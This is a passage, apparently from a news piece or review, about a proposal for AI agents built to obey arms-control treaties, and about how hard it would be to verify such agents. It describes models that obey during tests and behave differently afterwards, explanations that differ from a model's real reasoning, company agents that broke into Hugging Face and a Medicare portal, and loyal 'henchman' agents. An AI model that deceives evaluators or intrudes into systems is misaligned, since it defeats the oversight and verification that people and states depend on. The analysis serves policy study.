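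Such agents could help with two causes of delay. States dislike inspections because they reveal secrets, and a treaty might need fewer inspections if agents reliably obeyed it. The agents would also make it harder for a government to break the treaty while denying that it had given the order. The article calls loyal but lawless agents "henchmen" and warns that other states would assume the worst about their violations, even unintended ones.

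AI systems have shown some skill at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition for students, and judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Models can give different answers when the wording changes slightly, and they sometimes invent sources.

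An agent's explanation may not be the real reason for its decision. In one set of experiments the article cites, models correctly described how lawyers identify unwritten international law but did not follow that method. A model might also obey the treaty during tests and behave differently afterwards. Even a small failure rate could matter with many agents. If a country's agents had 10,000 opportunities to break the treaty each day and refused 99.9 per cent of them, they would still breach it ten times a day.

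The hardest problem for negotiators is that each government would have to prove it was still using the agreed agents. A state could show inspectors a compliant agent and use a different one elsewhere, or send a forbidden task to a department the treaty did not cover. Ruling this out might require giving inspectors access to models and data centres, which China already opposes. Governments could then end up disputing the inspection of their software instead of their conduct.

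The article also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to a company. Obedient agents also wouldn't necessarily enforce a cap on training, because human engineers could still build a larger model without their help. Two governments could start with something easier to check, such as a joint test of whether their agents refuse to attack hospitals or power grids.
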